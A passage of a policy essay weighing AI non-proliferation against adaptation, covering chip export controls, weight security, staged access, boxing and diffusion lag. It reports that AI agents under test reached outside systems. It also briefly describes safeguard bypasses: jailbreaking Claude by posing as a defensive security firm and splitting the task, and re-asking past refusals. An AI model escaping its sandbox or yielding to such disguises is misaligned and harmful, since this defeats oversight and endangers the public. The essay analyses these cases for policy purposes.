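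Hendrycks and colleagues call this threat of sabotage Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Sabotage could start a war, and threatening it does little to stop people who have no data centres to lose. They therefore recommend non-proliferation to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists.

Their rule for restricting a dual-use technology depends first on whether it favours attack or defence. If it favours defence, everyone should have it. If it favours attack but can do only local harm, they leave the question open. If it favours attack and the harm could grow into a catastrophe, states should limit its spread. They put AI that could help people make pathogens in this last category because cures take a long time. They also include AI that could help people attack power grids and water systems, because the operators often can't update their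 software. They consider frequently updated programs, such as the Chrome browser, more resilient.

Frequent updates may protect people less than they assumed. Firefox's developers publish their fixes before users receive them. In October 2026, the research institute Epoch AI reported on its *Open-weight models* page that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

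The rule is also easier to apply to a single capability than to a whole model, because a model with a dangerous capability may also help a pupil with algebra. Restricting the whole model to prevent one harmful use would block many useful ones, so whether a control is worthwhile depends heavily on how precisely it can target the dangerous capability.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and training a leading model takes a huge number of them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. They want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium.

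The narrowest bottleneck is in the machines that make the chips. Chip makers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the makers of the most advanced chips depend on them. Nielsen wrote in January 2024 that the United States had pressed ASML in 2018 to restrict its sales to China, and that similar restrictions continued. Based on what people in the industry told him, he thought rivals might need well over a decade to copy ASML's machines, though they disagreed about why.

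By 2023 the Chinese company SMIC was making fairly advanced phone chips without those machines. It used older equipment to print some layers in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light, though it had not yet made a working chip. ASML's position therefore gives other governments control over the best chips for years, but probably not for decades.

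American policy on the chips themselves has changed several times since the first broad controls of October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is powerful but a generation behind the Blackwell chips, which Nvidia still may not sell there. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that officials set in January, including that each chip pass independent tests in the United States and that sales to China not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers.

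By 11 May, officials had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and comparable chips from the American company AMD to firms with links to China. This was about a quarter of the number the companies had asked for, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). But in November the Chinese government, which wants its companies to use Chinese processors, was doing more than the American government to keep these chips out of China. Some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for the Chinese government's permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s that month without explaining why.

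American controls on sales also left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one abroad. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an American think tank's estimate that rented capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the gap in its controls on remote access to US AI chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies from China, Russia and some other countries access to more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a licence, because American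 officials think resale to China is more likely there. The rule also repealed a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that officials had never enforced. China promised countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

Some chips will still get past the controls. A company might rent 700 of them in each of several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each one. Smugglers can also supply chips. Singh reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers built their latest models with the banned Blackwell chips.

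China can also make more use of its own chips. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) describes how Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting hundreds of them, helped by China's plentiful electricity. One such system outperformed Nvidia's H800, a chip designed for the Chinese market, when running a large DeepSeek model.

Hendrycks and colleagues want chips to report their location, which they expect would reduce smuggling but not end it. A trusted computer sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a signal from Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least about 17 milliseconds to get there and back. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can't pass for one in a Singapore data centre. If a chip fails this check, its built-in software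 could shut it down.

The controls are hard to evaluate because their supporters want different things from them. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement about the goal of the controls. A limit of 750 chips may slow a Chinese company that wants to train a leading model, but it doesn't affect a terrorist who needs only eight chips to run a model that somebody else has trained.

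### Model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The weights are numbers, also called parameters, stored in a file. A model with 671 billion parameters takes up about 671 gigabytes if each parameter needs one byte. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in an hour and a half. If the developer let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the computers that hold the weights, the theft would take 67 days, giving staff more time to notice.

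Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend giving fewer employees access to the weights, checking their backgrounds more thoroughly and having governments warn companies about foreign hackers. They do not think a company can keep its weights from a superpower. Securing them that well might take years and mean moving the staff to an isolated site. They write that companies would also have to dismiss researchers who are Chinese citizens, who make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies.

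They accept this weakness because they think publication is more dangerous than theft by a rival state. A government that steals a model has reasons not to start an epidemic, whereas anyone, including terrorists, can download a published model. This argument holds only if the state keeps the stolen model to itself. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

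Developers also publish weights deliberately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several benefits of this. For example, a hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone, and researchers can study how the model works. But the developer can't withdraw the model later or watch how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers mostly got around the refusals by asking again.

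Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models that match expert virologists. The agreement would be much narrower than a ban on open models, but it would need China's support because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models. Even the voluntary American system for reviewing the cyber risks of new models does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

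Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a break-in in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the research group SaferAI thinks this exaggerates the benefit, because criminals can change their methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right, since small hospitals usually lack the staff that technology companies have to put a new model to use at once.

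### Access to hosted models

If a model stays on its developer's servers, every request passes through them. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, scan questions and answers for signs of misuse, check who its customers are, and close the accounts of people who try to get round the rules. It can also give a virologist more freedom than an anonymous new user.

Several imperfect barriers can work well together. Suppose that a model's training, a filter and a monitoring team each miss one harmful request in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. But a convincing disguise may get a request past every barrier, so the rate could stay close to one in ten. In the attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the hackers told Claude that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests, and gave it the work in small pieces that each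 looked harmless.

Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. Nouri is less impressed, pointing out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 produced detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses when testers attacked it, and that companies spend far more on capabilities than on safety.

People can also copy part of a hosted model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Refusals offer some protection, because the copy learns little about hacking if the original refuses to answer questions about it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason why Moonshot's latest open model is much weaker at hacking than its American competitors.

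Some developers now use staged access for the most dangerous functions, letting in a few trusted users first and others later. Anthropic's Project Glasswing worked this way. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability under the company's safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. OpenAI plans to extend access through a programme called Daybreak.

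A short list of users is easier to check and watch. But if it leaves out the volunteers who maintain open-source software or the engineers at a small water company, they can't use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Adding them creates more accounts that a thief could take over. If each approved organisation has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of its account in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with ten organisations and 63 per cent with 100.

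### The running system

Developers can also limit what an AI system can reach while it runs, a practice known as boxing. They can disconnect its computers from every outside network (air-gapping) or run it in a sandbox, an artificial environment with no route to real machines. They can also withhold information that would help it plan an escape, and monitor it with other software. These measures work because a data centre has a limited number of connections to the outside, like the doors and air ducts of a virus laboratory.

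Boxing conflicts with what customers want. AI agents carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser. They are useful largely because they can act on the outside world, but each tool is also a possible way out of the box. Tests of hacking ability are especially awkward, since they need realistic targets and one wrong setting may connect the agent to real systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems, and both paused some work while they improved their safeguards.

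Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having people review an AI system's work as a last safeguard, but they admit that this would slow automated research to human speed. A company racing others will therefore be tempted to review less. Outsiders may also know little about what happens inside a company before it releases a model. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that government reviews of new releases fail to address this, although some of the most serious future risks might come from models that companies use internally.

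### How quickly capabilities spread

If none of the four controls is permanent, their value depends on the diffusion lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. Researchers usually estimate this lag by taking a new open-weight model and checking how long ago the best closed models reached the same score.

On 29 May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the most capable models since January. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests of general ability, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at around three months.

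AISI's estimate of four to seven months, published in July 2026, covers only cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives this second comparison less weight because there were fewer simulations than short tasks. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with either Claude model.

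These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its index of cyber ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

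AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open developers kept to AISI's range, one of their models would match it between August and November that year, though they may take longer to match this latest advance. An attacker also needs computers to run the model. Some open-weight models run only on expensive servers, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best closed models within a year.

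### Toner's objection

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner accepts most of Hendrycks and colleagues' account of the danger. She agrees that advanced AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some groups would attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she thinks an indefinite effort to keep such AI from spreading would fail and damage people's freedom.

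Toner's argument depends on the difference between two goals. A government may want to control whoever has the best model in the world at a given time. Training that model takes a huge data centre and gets more expensive every year, so chip controls can help. Or the government may want to control a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner recreate smallpox. The cost of reproducing such an ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. Toner writes that a task that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters can often run on a good laptop a couple of years later.

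She compares this to an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner would use the delay before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She suggests helping operators of power and water systems improve their security, building AI tools for defence, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling who develops and uses AI gets harder as the number of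 developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Toner still welcomes delays of months or years before developers publish the weights of their best models, and she supports screening DNA orders. She also says her argument doesn't apply to AI systems that escape human control, a problem people have no experience with. She disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues mainly about how long controls on misuse can last. The measured lags support her view, since open models have been catching up within months despite American chip controls.

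But adaptation may also fail. Toner says she is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years. In that case, a supporter of strict controls could argue that even an unpleasant and leaky system is better than preparations that come too late. Whether that argument holds depends on whether the controls would delay the threats long enough for defences to be ready.

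### Counting the months of exposure

The earlier example of a germ that arrives before its vaccine has a counterpart in AI. If a dangerous capability in a closed model becomes available to everyone after L months, and defences against it are ready after D months, people are exposed for

D − L

months if D is larger than L, and for none if it isn't. If L is 4, as in Epoch AI's estimate for open models, and D is 9, the exposure lasts 5 months.

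| Change | L | D | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| **Controls delay the spread by two months** | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| **Defenders finish two months sooner** | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| **Both** | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| **Controls delay the spread by two months but slow the defenders by three** | 6 | 12 | 6 |

An extra month of delay again helps as much as cutting preparation time by a month, so a government should begin with whichever is cheaper. The last row shows that if controls also keep the new model from the people who repair software, exposure can rise even though the capability spreads more slowly. Staged access is meant to avoid this by giving defenders access first.

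Better ways of preparing may also stay useful for longer. If a new dangerous capability appears every six months and each brings five months of exposure, people are exposed for five months out of every six. Holding back one model's weights helps only with that model, but a hospital that learns to install repairs in a week will also be safer from later attacks. If forecasts let defenders begin work three months before a capability appears, D falls from 9 to 6 without anyone working faster.

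The formula's most serious omission is attacks by people who already have access. These might include a developer's own staff, an approved customer, somebody who has stolen the weights, or a state with an advanced model of its own. They don't have to wait L months. Let *a* be the number of attacks a month to expect from them, and *b* the extra number a month once everyone has the capability. If D is larger than L, the number to expect before the defences are ready is

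(a × D) + b × (D − L)

If *a* is 0.01, *b* is 0.05, L is 4 and D is 9, the expected number of attacks is 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34. Delaying the spread by two months lowers this to 0.24, while finishing the defences two months sooner lowers it to 0.22. Faster defence does slightly better because it also protects people from those who had access from the start. The difference would be much larger if *a* were 0.05, with totals of 0.60 for the longer delay and 0.50 for the faster defence. Once L is as long as D, delaying the spread further does not reduce the expected number of attacks.

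The model has other gaps. It counts attacks but not how many people each would kill. It treats a defence as ready everywhere on a single day, although some hospitals will install a software repair in a week and others never will. It also assumes that defenders know the danger and can prepare for it, which fits software repairs better than vaccines against unfamiliar pathogens. If a danger has no defence, D never ends, and a longer lag only postpones the exposure.

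### Who controls the controllers

Whoever decides who may use advanced AI gains power over everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues mention opponents of chip controls who fear they would concentrate power and even make a world government possible. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss the opponents' whole programme, which includes publishing the best models, because it assumes that AI favours defence. Their objection is a reason to doubt that unlimited publication is safe, but it doesn't show that officials would use their control over chips well.

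*Superintelligence Strategy* answers the objection better elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a single American project to build superintelligence, and expect several states to keep advanced AI and hold one another in check. Within a country, they would rather make developers liable for the harm their models cause than require them to get licences. Competition between states may stop one government from dominating the world, but it doesn't protect citizens from their own government.

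The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* focuses on cost and democratic accountability. The institute regards nuclear non-proliferation as enormously costly but at least partly enforceable, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has a comparable bottleneck as long as a capability requires a giant data centre. Once that capability runs on ordinary computers, enforcing limits on its use would mean monitoring the general public.

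Control can also be arbitrary long before it is total. Lawfare criticises the American government's reviews of new models for relying on unknown standards, obscure rules and contested legal authority, so that a company's relations with officials may matter as much as its safety. Chip licences have similar problems. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of the export control bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Private companies hold some of this power too. OpenAI decides, without any say from voters, which security researchers may use Astra's full cyber functions.

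Publishing the weights would still leave much of this power with whoever owns the most chips, because a company with 100,000 chips can run far more copies of a model than a person with one. Limits on access could also come with protections, such as published criteria, a right of appeal, or Buterin's requirement that several independent bodies approve a decision.

The objection is strongest against permanent controls on fixed capabilities, which would have to cover more people as computing became cheaper. It is much weaker against a company that withholds one model's hacking functions for six months while others repair their software. A legal limit that expires after a year unless the legislature renews it would fall in between, though a government that expects a new danger every few months will always have a reason to ask for renewal.
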